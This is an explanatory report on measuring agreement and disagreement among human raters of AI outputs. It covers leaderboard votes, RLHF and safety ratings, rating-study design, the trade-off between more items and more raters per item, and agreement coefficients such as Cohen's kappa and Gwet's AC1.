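# Consensus analysis of human ratings of AI outputs: measuring agreement, reporting disagreement and tracking change over time

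## Ratings, raters and the kinds of disagreement

Developers and researchers judge AI models largely by asking people to rate what the models produce. A rater might mark a chatbot's reply acceptable or unacceptable, score it from 1 to 5, or pick the better of two replies. Several people often rate the same reply, and they often disagree. Consensus analysis is the study of how far raters agree, why they disagree, whether most of them share a judgment, and whether that judgment changes over time. Its methods come mostly from survey research, psychometrics (the measurement of abilities and attitudes) and the social sciences, where researchers sorted texts by hand long before language models existed.

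In this report, an item is one output, one conversation, or a pair of outputs to compare, and a rater is a person who rates items. Other writers call raters annotators, labellers, coders, judges or voters.

### Who rates, and what the ratings decide

Anyone can be a rater on Arena, a website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two models side by side, and votes before the site shows the models' names. By June 2026, visitors had submitted more than 10 million of these comparisons, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). The company uses the votes to rank the models on a public leaderboard and shares some of the feedback with developers, according to Arena's *How It Works*.

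Other people do this work for money. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce behind the big chatbots that includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs and a side gig, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Crowdworkers, who pick up short tasks on online platforms, cost less, and specialists cost more. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on rating projects, and all ten mentioned struggling to choose raters. They regarded experts as the gold standard, but seven said that a lack of money or time kept them from using experts regularly.

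Ratings have several uses besides leaderboards. In safety tests, people judge whether a model's replies could do harm. For one dataset, DICES, 123 raters judged 350 chatbot conversations on 16 dimensions of safety. Developers also use ratings to train models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of replies or score single ones, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and developers then adjust the language model so that its replies earn high predicted ratings. Anything in the raters' answers, including misreadings, can therefore end up in the model.

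A newer use of human ratings is to check whether automated judges, which are language models that rate other models' outputs in place of people, rate as people would. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual check, which is to collect several human ratings per item, merge them into one "gold" label and measure how often the automated judge matches it. So even an evaluation with no human raters usually depends on human ratings collected earlier.

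### Three forms of rating

Ratings come as categories, scores or preferences. A category puts an output in a class, such as toxic or not toxic. A score places it on a scale, commonly 1 to 5 and sometimes 0 to 100. A preference records which of two outputs the rater thinks is better, often with a tie as a third option.

Categories and scores are both absolute ratings, meaning the rater judges one item against a standard. The standard is the rater's own, so one person's 3 may be another's 4. A preference needs no such standard because the rater compares two outputs with each other. It also gives less information, because a rater who thinks both outputs are terrible can record the same preference as a rater who thinks both are excellent.

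Arena's voting buttons mix preferences with absolute ratings. A visitor can vote for the left reply, the right reply, a tie, or "both are bad", which is an absolute rating inside a preference task. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) models this vote. Let q_a and q_b be the quality of the two replies as the rater perceives it, and let r be the lowest quality the rater will accept. The rater votes "both are bad" when max(q_a, q_b) < r, and otherwise votes for the better reply. Suppose a rater puts reply A at 6 and reply B at 4. If r is 5, the rater votes for A. If r is 7, the rater votes "both are bad", although the replies are the same and the rater still thinks A is better. This matters when comparing ratings from different years, because a rater's standard can change while the order of two replies stays the same.

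### What one number leaves out

Most researchers settle for one to five raters per item, as Korn and Welty (2026) note in *Building better AI benchmarks*. These researchers then reduce each item's ratings to a single value. They usually keep only the most common rating, called the majority label, when the ratings are categories, and they take the mean when the ratings are scores.

Even five raters seldom all agree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people independently labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the data points. Researchers know that raters disagree but still merge their labels, often because they have no alternative. Some of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed their items were ambiguous but still needed a single label for the next step.

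Two invented replies show the cost. Ten raters score each of them from 1 to 5.

| | Middling reply | Divisive reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | ten 3s | five 1s and five 5s |
| Mean | 3 | 3 |
| Standard deviation (typical distance from the mean) | 0 | 2 |
| Pairs of raters who gave the same score | 45 of 45 | 20 of 45 |
| Most common rating | 3 | tie between 1 and 5 |

Half the raters thought the divisive reply excellent, half thought it useless, and nobody gave it a 3. The two replies look equally mediocre if only their means are kept, and a reward model trained on those means will treat them as equally good. A developer would surely want to know about the split before deciding what to do with the divisive reply.

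The majority label does no better here, because a tie-breaking rule has to pick 1 or 5. The problem is worse with small panels. A panel of three drawn at random from the ten raters has a one in six chance of coming entirely from one camp (20 of the 120 possible panels), and the dataset then records the most divisive reply possible as unanimous. Otherwise the panel splits 2–1, and the label is 1 or 5 depending on which raters were drawn.

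How much harm merging ratings does depends on what the merged number is for. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a test of the advice that models give, two raters score each response, and it counts as a failure if their average is at least 2. A stricter rule would require both raters to give at least a 2, and a looser one would require only one of them to. The ranking of models was nearly the same under all three rules, but the failure rates differed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.0% under the stricter rule and 1.7% under the looser one. Merging may therefore lose little for someone who wants to know which model is safest, but someone who wants to know how often a model fails has to say whose judgment of failure counts.

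*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) suggests that training on merged labels also makes models overconfident on the inputs where people disagree, because those labels present value judgments as facts. Its evidence comes from one dataset of social media posts and concerns the line between hateful and merely offensive posts. It extends the claim to reward models and safety tests only as a hypothesis.

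### Agreement, reliability, consensus and correctness

People use these four words almost interchangeably, and much confusion about ratings starts there.

Agreement is how often raters give an item the same rating, or how close their ratings are. Every pair of ratings matches for the middling reply, and 44% of pairs match for the divisive one. Some matches happen by chance, so analysts usually report coefficients that correct for this.

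Reliability is the extent to which a score would stay the same with other raters from the same pool. The score can be one person's rating or an average, and an average can be reliable even when individual ratings are far apart. If half of a large pool would give the divisive reply a 1 and the other half a 5, the pool's average is 3. The average of 100 raters from that pool has a standard error of 2/√100 = 0.2, so it will fall between 2.6 and 3.4 about 95% of the time, and another 100 raters would give much the same result. With five raters, the standard error is about 0.9, and the average cannot equal 3 because no mix of five 1s and 5s adds up to 15.

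Merging ratings also removes noise. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models' labels generally matched the majority label of three human coders better than they matched the labels of individual coders. This is what one would expect if merging cancels out some of each coder's quirks.

Consensus is a judgment that most of a stated group shares at a stated time. A reply that divides raters has no consensus, even if its average rating is stable. A majority label doesn't prove consensus either, because agreement between two raters out of three is weak evidence about the rest of the group. Consensus is also more a property of individual items than of datasets. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) sorted the items of existing benchmarks by high, partial and low consensus among the human raters, and found that a single overall agreement score hides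 how much the items differ.

Raters can agree with each other, and give the same answer each time, and still be wrong. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who check the claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression. The claim is false, but both people mark it "unverifiable", and both do so again when they see it a second time. Something similar can happen when people rate chatbots. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites earlier work in which people judged assertive replies to be more factual than they were.

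Pursuing agreement among raters can lead a project astray. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorted television shows by type of violence and concentrated on getting their raters to agree. The raters did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept.

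Kraus and Kroll place rating tasks on a scale of subjectivity. At one end are tasks such as counting how often the name "Susan" appears in a document, where a rater who differs has probably miscounted. Identifying what a blurred image shows falls somewhere in the middle. At the other end are questions such as whether a remark is sexist, which people answer from their own experience and beliefs. These questions have no single correct label, but an analyst can still ask how many people share a judgment, and which people.

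### Four sources of disagreement

Raters differ for four broad reasons.

- Slips. A tired rater who knows perfectly well that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is marks the statement as false.
- An unclear task. The instructions ask for each name in a text to go under "location" or "organisation", and then comes a sentence that starts "Berlin decided". *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) uses this example: the city's name stands for a government, and unless the instructions cover such cases, careful raters will go both ways.
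- Different tastes or values. Kraus and Kroll imagine raters who must pick out religious speech and who meet the line "The pure misery in these men's eyes is heartbreaking. Bless them!" Whether that counts depends on what religion has meant in the rater's own life.
- No settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one rater scored the same chatbot greeting on three occasions and gave it a low score, a middling one and the highest possible. The rater probably had no view about the greeting, but the form wanted a number.

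Other schemes treat missing information as a separate source of disagreement. Harvey and colleagues distinguish unclear instructions from items that lack the information a rater needs. An earlier scheme by Sandri and colleagues, which *Beyond Consensus* (2026) summarises, lists missing information alongside sloppiness, ambiguity and subjectivity. Neither scheme has a category for raters who have no opinion, though survey researchers have known about such people since the 1960s.

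These sources of disagreement can look identical in the data. When two out of three raters call a post hateful, the third may have misread it or may draw the line elsewhere, and three ratings are too few to tell which. But the remedies differ. Training reduces slips but doesn't resolve differences in values, and clearer instructions help with cases like "Berlin decided". Harvey and colleagues note that some managers have mistaken the effects of an unclear task for careless work and refused to pay large numbers of raters, which leaves the instructions as unclear as before.

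### How disagreement stopped counting as error

For a long time, most dataset builders assumed that every item had one right label and that disagreement only obscured it. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method, which researchers still build on, that estimates the right labels and each rater's error rates together. Other researchers discarded the items on which raters disagreed. The assumption is sensible for a question like "Does this image contain a bird?", as Plank (2022) acknowledges in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*.

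Researchers who studied meaning and conversation kept finding items on which competent people differed, even after more training in some cases. In the 2010s Aroyo and Welty argued that a text may have a range of reasonable readings. Researchers using their approach, CrowdTruth, look for the causes of disagreement in the item, the available labels and the rater. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) presents it as an alternative to both majority vote and expert labels. In 2019 Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied judgments of whether one sentence follows from another and found plausible variation in at least a fifth of their data. Plank drew this work together and proposed the term "human label variation", because "disagreement" implies that the two views cannot both hold. Some researchers now also test whether a model can predict what individual raters will say, or how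 often they will differ, which *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls perspectivist evaluation.

Some supporters of the newer view would treat every rating as equally valid, but Kraus and Kroll object that rating data always contain noise, whatever else they contain. Ghafouri and colleagues go further. They argue that people who want to preserve disagreement and people who want to average it away both assume that a preference lies behind each response, and that this assumption should be checked before anyone argues about how to combine the responses.

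## Planning the rating: questions, items and number of raters

An analyst can only study disagreement that the ratings contain. If only one person rates each item, the ratings contain none, even if people would disagree about the item.

Votes on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) come close to this extreme. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) examined pairs of models with at least 200 votes that picked a winner. In more than 99.9% of cases, only one visitor had voted on a given prompt for a given pair. Such votes can show which of two models people prefer overall, but not whether two people would disagree about the same two replies.

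### Scores, preferences or both

Absolute ratings are more flexible than preferences because an analyst can turn ratings into preferences later but cannot recover scores from preferences. *BayesJudge* (2026) converted the ratings in SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had scored, into 8,000 judgments on 1,000 pairs of summaries. Ties made up 14.7% of the judgments, with little difference between experts and crowdworkers.

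Preferences, on the other hand, pick up small differences that a coarse scale misses. A rater who gives two replies a 4 may still like one of them more. *SAM Audio* (2025), which presents a model that isolates sounds in a recording, describes a method that collects both scores and preferences. Raters judge two outputs side by side, score each one and say which they prefer. They agreed more under this method than when they gave only scores or only preferences. Judging outputs side by side also narrowed the confidence interval for the difference between two models by up to about 20%, compared with scoring each output alone. The combined method takes about two minutes per item, compared with one minute for a preference alone.

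Showing outputs together also changes the scores, because raters score an output lower when it appears beside a better one. A 3 given beside a better output is therefore not directly comparable to a 3 given to an output shown alone. Anyone who plans to compare scores across years should present the outputs in the same way each year.

The format depends on what the analyst wants to claim. The analyst needs absolute ratings to claim that most people find a model's replies acceptable. Preferences suit the narrower claim that people like one of two similar models better.

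### "Tie" and "unsure"

If 100 people compare two replies and split 50–50, they may hold strong, opposite views, or they may all see no difference and choose at random because the form requires a choice. A "tie" button distinguishes these cases, since hardly anyone will press it in the first and almost everyone will in the second.

Rating forms need an "unsure" button separate from "tie". If raters who can't follow either of two proofs press "tie", along with raters who judged the proofs equally good, the analyst will overestimate how many people consider the proofs equal. An "unsure" button also gives people with no settled opinion an alternative to picking an arbitrary number. Raters in a hurry can use it to skip hard items, though, so it helps to check how often each rater presses it. Some projects also ask raters to mark every answer they could defend.

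The plan should also specify how the analysis will treat ties, because this can change the result. In Lee's data, the median tie rate was 11.4% across all pairs of models and 21.1% across the close pairs. Lee's main analysis drops ties, which makes models look further apart. With ties dropped, the closest tenth of pairs had margins below 13.3 percentage points, where the margin is the distance between a model's share of the votes and 50%. When Lee counted each tie as half a vote for each side, that cutoff fell to 10.5 points.

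Ties matter just as much when an analyst checks an automated judge against people. *ReFigBench* (2026) tests how well models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. Its automated judge picked the same winner as a human rater in 72.4% of the comparisons where the rater named a winner. With "tie" as a third possible answer, agreement fell to between 51% and 53%, depending on how small a gap in the judge's scores counted as a tie. A reader who sees only the 72.4% will overestimate how well the judge agrees with people.

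### Candidates that people can disagree about

Raters can only choose among the replies they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all the replies shown are secular, both groups have to choose on tone or length, and they may well choose the same one. The analyst then records agreement among people who would have split over a religious reply.

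Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, measured how far this problem extends. The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and picked the best of four replies to each. The researchers chose three of the replies to differ in values, one at each end of a scale and one in the middle. The fourth was an ordinary reply from a Llama model. They used these choices to place each person on two scales from an international survey of values. One runs from traditional to secular, and the other from an emphasis on security, which the survey calls "survival", to an emphasis on self-expression. People in all five countries were spread widely over both scales.

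The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models and used an automated judge to place the replies on the same scales. In English, almost all the models' scores were in the secular, self-expressive corner. Zhang and colleagues found that they covered only 41% of people's scores, counting a person as covered if they scored at or above the lowest model score on both scales. Someone far more secular than any of the models can therefore count as covered. The 41% is a rough measure of overlap, not the share of people who like what the models write.

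Developers usually get candidates by drawing several replies at random from a model, which adds little variety. Averaged across models, only 15% of sets of four such replies included a traditional reply, and 30% included a survival one. Making word choice more random did not reliably help. Zhang and colleagues propose asking one model for four replies at once and telling it that they should represent diverse values. This raised the two figures to 60% and 53%. Models also learned people's differing preferences better from replies that one model produced this way than from ordinary replies by 21 models.

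Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. At least ten people rated each of more than 2,500 sets of replies, which is enough raters to study disagreement on individual items.

Deliberately different replies divide people more than a chatbot's usual replies do, so a dataset built from them will overstate how often people disagree in ordinary use. A study that needs such replies but also wants to estimate ordinary disagreement should include some ordinary replies and label them.

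### Who rates which items

If one group of raters gives the first half of the items a mean rating of 3.8 and another group gives the second half 3.3, the first half may be better or its raters may be more lenient. Nobody can tell which unless some people rate items from both halves.

The surest solution is for everyone to rate everything, as in DICES, but this gets expensive. A cheaper one is to rotate raters through the batches. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, did this for translations from English into German with seven raters, A to G. A, B and C rated the first batch of documents, B, C and D the second, and so on round the circle, so that shared raters connect all the batches. For translations into Chinese, one group of three raters rated half the documents and a separate group of three rated the other half,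 so an analyst cannot compare severity across the two groups.

To compare models, the same rater should judge every model's output for a given prompt. A severe rater then lowers all the models' scores alike, and a rater's strong feelings about the topic also affect all the scores. For the German translations, this roughly doubled the stability of the rankings compared with assigning translations to raters at random.

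A rating depends on the quality of the item, the rater's severity, the rater's particular reaction to that item, and chance. With one rating per person per item, an analyst cannot separate the particular reaction from chance. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, makes the same point about models that answer each test question only once. Hidden repeats solve this problem by showing raters some items a second time, without telling them, and long enough after the first time that they have forgotten their answer.

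Suppose the average squared difference between two people's scores for the same item is 1.6, after the analyst adjusts for severity. If the average squared difference between one person's two scores for the same item is 0.4, chance accounts for a quarter of the disagreement between people, and lasting differences of opinion account for the rest. If it is also 1.6, chance accounts for all of the disagreement.

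If the project stores only merged labels, the information about how raters disagreed is lost. Each rating should have its own row, with the item, a code for the rater, the date and the version of the instructions. The codes let an analyst identify raters who score harshly and match repeat ratings by the same person, and the dates let the analyst look for change over time. The project should also include anchor items, which stay in the rating stream unchanged for years, from the start, because the early ratings can't be collected later.

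### More items or more raters per item

A budget of 1,000 ratings covers either one rating on each of 1,000 items or 20 ratings on each of 50 items. Korn and Welty call these the forest and tree approaches. If N is the number of items and K is the number of raters per item, the budget is N × K.

For a model's average score, more items are better. Let V_items be the variance of quality between items, and V_raters the variance of ratings around each item's own mean. If new people rate each item, the average over all the ratings has a standard error of

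√(V_items/N + V_raters/(N × K)).

The squared standard error of the mean rating is the variance between items divided by the number of items, N, plus the variance between ratings of the same item divided by the total number of ratings. If the total number of ratings is fixed, the second term is the same for any split between items and raters, but the first grows as N shrinks. If both variances are 1, the standard error is 0.045 for 1,000 items with one rating each and 0.145 for 50 items with 20 ratings each.

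Estimates for individual items, by contrast, are more precise with more raters per item. The standard error of one item's mean is √(V_raters/K), so if V_raters is 1, it is 1 with a single rating and 0.22 with 20. Detecting a split also takes several raters. If the pool divides 70–30 over an item, 37% of randomly drawn panels of three will be unanimous, compared with 17% of panels of five and 3% of panels of ten.

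#### What the simulations found

Pandita, Korn and colleagues studied this trade-off by simulation in *Forest vs Tree* (2025), because collecting real ratings for every combination would have cost too much. They fitted statistical distributions to real ratings, then drew artificial ratings from those distributions. The real ratings covered social media comments judged for toxicity, the DICES conversations, tweets about jobs, and D3code, a collection that people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness.

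In each run, the simulator generated human ratings and answers from two imaginary models. Model A answered in the same way as the human raters, and model B did the same but with a set amount of distortion added. A was therefore better by design, and a sound evaluation should have detected the difference. The researchers checked whether the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05) for budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and for 1 to 500 raters per item.

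The result depended on the metric used to score the models. Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's majority label matches the human one. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the human and model percentages for each label. If 60% of people call a comment toxic and 90% of a model's answers do, the item counts as a perfect match under accuracy but has a total variation of ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.

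The table shows the smallest budget that detected the difference at one distortion level (0.3) and the number of raters per item that worked best with that budget.

| Source of ratings | Categories | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: budget | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2 | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 3 | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
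| D3code | 2 | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Jobs, question 1 | 5 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs, question 3 | 12 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

When two models are compared on accuracy, adding items usually helps more than adding raters per item. Extra raters make the majority label steadier for both models, and B's mild distortion seldom changes which answer is most common. B's majority labels therefore become as good as A's, and there are fewer items left on which to tell the models apart. In one simulation with 2,500 toxicity ratings, A scored better than B on accuracy in 86% of runs with one rater per item, but in only 23% with 250. On total variation, A still scored better in 87% of runs with 250 raters per item.

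The third jobs question is an exception, probably because one rating is a poor estimate of the most popular of twelve answers. In artificial data with uneven categories, the best number of raters for accuracy rose from 1 with two categories to 10 with five categories and 80 with twelve.

Pandita and colleagues conclude that, for every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, nearly always with more than ten raters per item. That is a modest number, but comparing models that differ less than A and B would take more ratings. The researchers have not checked the result by collecting new ratings.

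A companion study of numerical scores, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), reached a similar conclusion. When the study compared models by how far their scores fell from the human mean, reliable significance testing required at least 25 raters per item, even with 1,000 items. When it counted only which model came closer on each item, adding items helped more than adding raters, because a small shift in the scores rarely changes which model is closer.

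#### When the same people rate many items

These simulations treat every rating as if it came from a new person. In practice one person rates many items, and that person's severity affects all of them. If severity varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the same five people rate everything, their average severity has a standard error of 0.5/√5 ≈ 0.22, whether they rate 50 items or 5,000.

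Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this by following raters across the items they had rated, which meant they needed more ratings and more people. On a measure of the distance between a model's answers and human answers, the best number of raters per item for DICES rose from 40 to 100, the most they tried. For the toxicity comments it rose from 9 to 20, and the smallest sufficient budget rose from 500 to 1,000 ratings. When the models differed less, no budget up to 50,000 ratings was enough to detect the difference on DICES using accuracy.

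The new study also weakens the rule that more items are better than more raters per item when the metric is accuracy. One rater per item was still best for the toxicity comments, but 40 were best for DICES. This analysis will be hard to repeat on most public benchmarks, which often leave out the rater codes it requires.

#### The case for one rating per item

Riley and colleagues recommend the opposite, a single rating on as many items as possible. Professional translators marked errors in machine translations of 181 documents, and the number and seriousness of the errors determined each score. Three translators rated every translation. The researchers then simulated many smaller studies by sampling from these ratings, and compared the simulated studies in pairs. Their measure, stable ranking probability, is the share of pairs in which the second study puts the systems in the same order wherever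 the first found a significant difference. Studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents.

These findings are compatible because the two groups have different goals. Riley and colleagues want to know which system is best on average, and the standard error formula shows that more items give a better estimate of an average. Distribution measures compare a model's answers with the range of human opinion on each item, which requires more than one rating per item. A team that follows Riley and colleagues' advice will get a stable ranking but learn nothing about disagreement. Riley and colleagues also warn that their advice may not suit non-expert raters.

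*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) likewise notes that the best way to spend a rating budget depends on the objective. It cites work by Dorner and Hardt in which, under certain assumptions about comparisons between two models, rating new items can be better than rating the same items again if the budget is large enough.

A team with both aims can split its ratings between them. With 3,000 ratings, it could have 2,000 items rated once and another 50 rated 20 times each. The 50 should be a random sample, because choosing items that look controversial would exaggerate how much people disagree.

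The closer the models are, the more ratings are needed in total. For preferences, Lee gives the rule n ≈ 2.63/δ², where n is the number of votes, excluding ties, that gives a 90% chance of detecting a margin of δ over 50% at the 5% significance level. If 56% of voters prefer one model, δ is 0.06 and the test needs about 730 votes. A test with 300 votes may well find no significant difference, but that would be weak evidence that the models are equally good.

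Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. This estimate is rough, because a percentage from 50 votes has a standard error of about 7 points, more than the 6-point margin in the example.

### How many raters make a mean reliable

When each item needs a dependable score of its own, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the number of raters required. Let r be the expected correlation between two people's ratings of the same items. The mean of k people's ratings then has a reliability of

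k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

The formula follows from the two variances above. The reliability of a single rating is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between items, r = V_items/(V_items + V_raters). Averaging k ratings divides V_raters by k, and rearranging gives the formula. It holds only if the additional raters come from the same pool as the first ones.

*PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026) applies the Spearman–Brown formula to ratings of creativity. In an earlier collection of drawings by people, the reliability of a single rating (r) was 0.39 and the typical drawing had eight ratings, so the reliability of the mean rating was 8 × 0.39 / (1 + 7 × 0.39) = 0.84.

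PainterBench tests how creatively AI models can turn a few given lines into a drawing. It aimed for a reliability of at least 0.75, for which the formula simplifies to k = 3(1 − r)/r, rounded up. A pilot with 30 drawings gave an estimated r of 0.33, which requires seven raters. But an estimate from 30 drawings is uncertain, and r could plausibly have been as low as 0.21. PainterBench therefore planned for the lower figure, which requires 12 raters.

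The full study justified the caution. The mean of 12 ratings had a reliability of 0.80, which corresponds to an r of about 0.25. Seven raters would have given a reliability of only 0.70.

The raters did not broadly agree about which drawings were creative, even though the reliability of their mean rating was 0.80. Agreement between individual raters was 0.25 on a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Enough raters will make almost any mean reliable. Even if r is only 0.05, 57 raters bring the reliability to 0.75. A reliable mean is therefore not evidence of consensus, and analysts have to look for consensus in the individual ratings.

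## Measuring agreement with coefficients

The simplest way to look for consensus in individual ratings is to count how often people agree. With two raters, percent agreement is the share of items that both rated the same way. With more raters, the analyst counts pairs of raters. If n people choose between two options and x of them choose the first, the number of agreeing pairs is

x(x − 1)/2 + (n − x)(n − x − 1)/2

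out of n(n − 1)/2. Percent agreement is the average share over all items.

Preferences work the same way. Suppose four people compare two replies and three of them prefer reply A. Those three agree with each other and disagree with the fourth, so 3 of the 6 pairs agree. An even split still gives 2 of 6, so the minimum agreement for four raters on a two-way choice is 33%. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, give a general formula for this minimum, which is 40% for five raters and 44% for ten. A panel of ten with 44% agreement is therefore split evenly, although the figure may suggest that it is almost halfway to unanimity.

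Measuring agreement requires a rule for counting ties. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students compare 720 pairs of chatbot replies, with two students per pair. The two students agreed 59% of the time when "no preference" counted as a separate answer, and 81% of the time when it counted as agreeing with any answer.

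Percent agreement cannot reveal errors that all the raters make. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, treats each rating as the sum of the right answer, an error shared by every rater, and the rater's own error. Comparing two ratings of the same item cancels the right answer and the shared error, leaving only the raters' own errors. Gun had four language models search company filings for numerical limits in loan agreements. In about 5% of the filings where all four found no limit, other models that read the whole filing found one. The coefficients below also compare ratings only with each other, so they cannot detect shared errors either.

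### Subtracting chance

Some agreement is luck. If two people each call 90% of replies safe without reading them, both will say "safe" about 81% of the replies (0.9 × 0.9) and "unsafe" about another 1% (0.1 × 0.1). They will agree 82% of the time. Most coefficients for categories correct for this with the same formula,

(p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree exactly as often as expected. Nobody can observe p_e, so the analyst has to assume a model of what chance would produce, and the coefficients differ in that model. With two categories, "safe" and "unsafe", the versions are as follows.

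| Coefficient | Number of raters | Chance agreement (p_e) |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | two | p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two raters' own shares of "safe" |
| Fleiss's kappa | two or more | p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of "safe" among all ratings |
| Gwet's AC1 | two or more | 2p(1 − p) |
| Brennan–Prediger | two or more | 0.5 |

K is the number of categories, and p_c is the share of ratings in category c. For Fleiss's kappa, p_e is the sum of p_c² over the categories. For AC1, it is the sum of p_c(1 − p_c) over the categories, divided by K − 1. For Brennan–Prediger, it is 1/K.

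Cohen's kappa suits two named raters who both rate everything, and Fleiss's kappa suits a pool of interchangeable raters. The two are usually close, but for the same number of disagreements, Cohen's kappa can, oddly, be higher when the raters differ in how often they use each label. Suppose two raters agree that 85 replies are safe and 5 are unsafe, and disagree about ten. If the ten disagreements split equally in both directions, both kappas are 0.44. If the first rater is the one who says "unsafe" all ten times, Fleiss's kappa stays at 0.44 but Cohen's rises to 0.46.

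### When one answer is much more common

In each example in the next table, two raters label 100 replies and agree on 90. The ten disagreements are split equally between the two directions. The examples differ only in how the 90 agreed replies are divided between the two labels.

| Both say safe | Both say unsafe | Kappa | AC1 | "Unsafe" labels that the other rater confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
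| 45 | 45 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 85 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 50% |
| 90 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.89 | 0% |

In the middle row, each rater says "safe" 90 times and "unsafe" 10 times. Chance agreement for kappa is therefore 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) = 0.88. In the top row, chance agreement is 0.5 under both formulas.

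Statisticians call this the prevalence problem, or the kappa paradox. It is common in safety ratings because most replies from a deployed chatbot are harmless.

*How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) is a review in which raters scored AI models for analysing maps and satellite images. It reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes on which almost every model earned the same score, even though the raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and all 14 for the other. *ragR* (2026) points out that kappa is zero if one rater uses a single label and the other uses two, however often they agree. When raters agree on everything, however, kappa is 1 if they used more than one label and undefined if they used only one. The 0.00 for the second attribute must therefore stand for "undefined", and readers could easily mistake it for a complete lack of agreement.

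Kappa and AC1 can also move in opposite directions when agreement hardly changes. Gun changed one rule about which documents counted. This raised the share of filings with a loan limit by about three percentage points, from one in five, but changed disagreement between any two models by at most 0.3 points. Suppose two models disagreed on exactly 5% of filings both times, while the share with a limit rose from 20% to 23%. Kappa would rise from 0.84 to 0.86 and AC1 would fall from 0.93 to 0.92, purely because their corrections for chance agreement changed. Someone who tracked only one coefficient would report a slight change in agreement that had not occurred.

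### The dispute over AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 in 2001 because he thought kappa's estimate of chance agreement was wrong. Kappa bases that estimate on the shares of "safe" and "unsafe" among all ratings, but most of those ratings are not guesses. Two raters who both call 85 harmless replies safe have presumably read them, so it makes little sense to attribute most of their agreement to chance. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that AC1's estimate of chance agreement cannot exceed 0.5. Konstantinidis and colleagues recommend AC1 when samples are small and one category is rare. In their simulations, cited by Menzner and Leidner, it often varied less from sample to sample than kappa did.

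One objection to AC1 is that it can be high even when raters label replies without reading them. Two raters who each say "safe" at random 90% of the time agree on 82% of replies by chance. Their kappa is 0, as it should be, but their AC1 is (0.82 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) = 0.78. Menzner and Leidner confirm that AC1 can be positive for independent raters, as can a coefficient with chance agreement fixed at 0.5. They also cite Vach and Gerke, who object that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what is being measured and doesn't fix the original problem.

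The objection seems right. Kappa measures how well raters distinguish safe replies from unsafe ones in a particular set, and a set with few unsafe replies provides little evidence of that. AC1 stays close to percent agreement when one category dominates, so it adds little to the raw figure. In a safety test, the rare category is usually the one that matters, and kappa's low value is a useful warning. The last column of the table is even more useful. In the bottom row, AC1 is 0.89, but the raters never agreed that a reply was unsafe.

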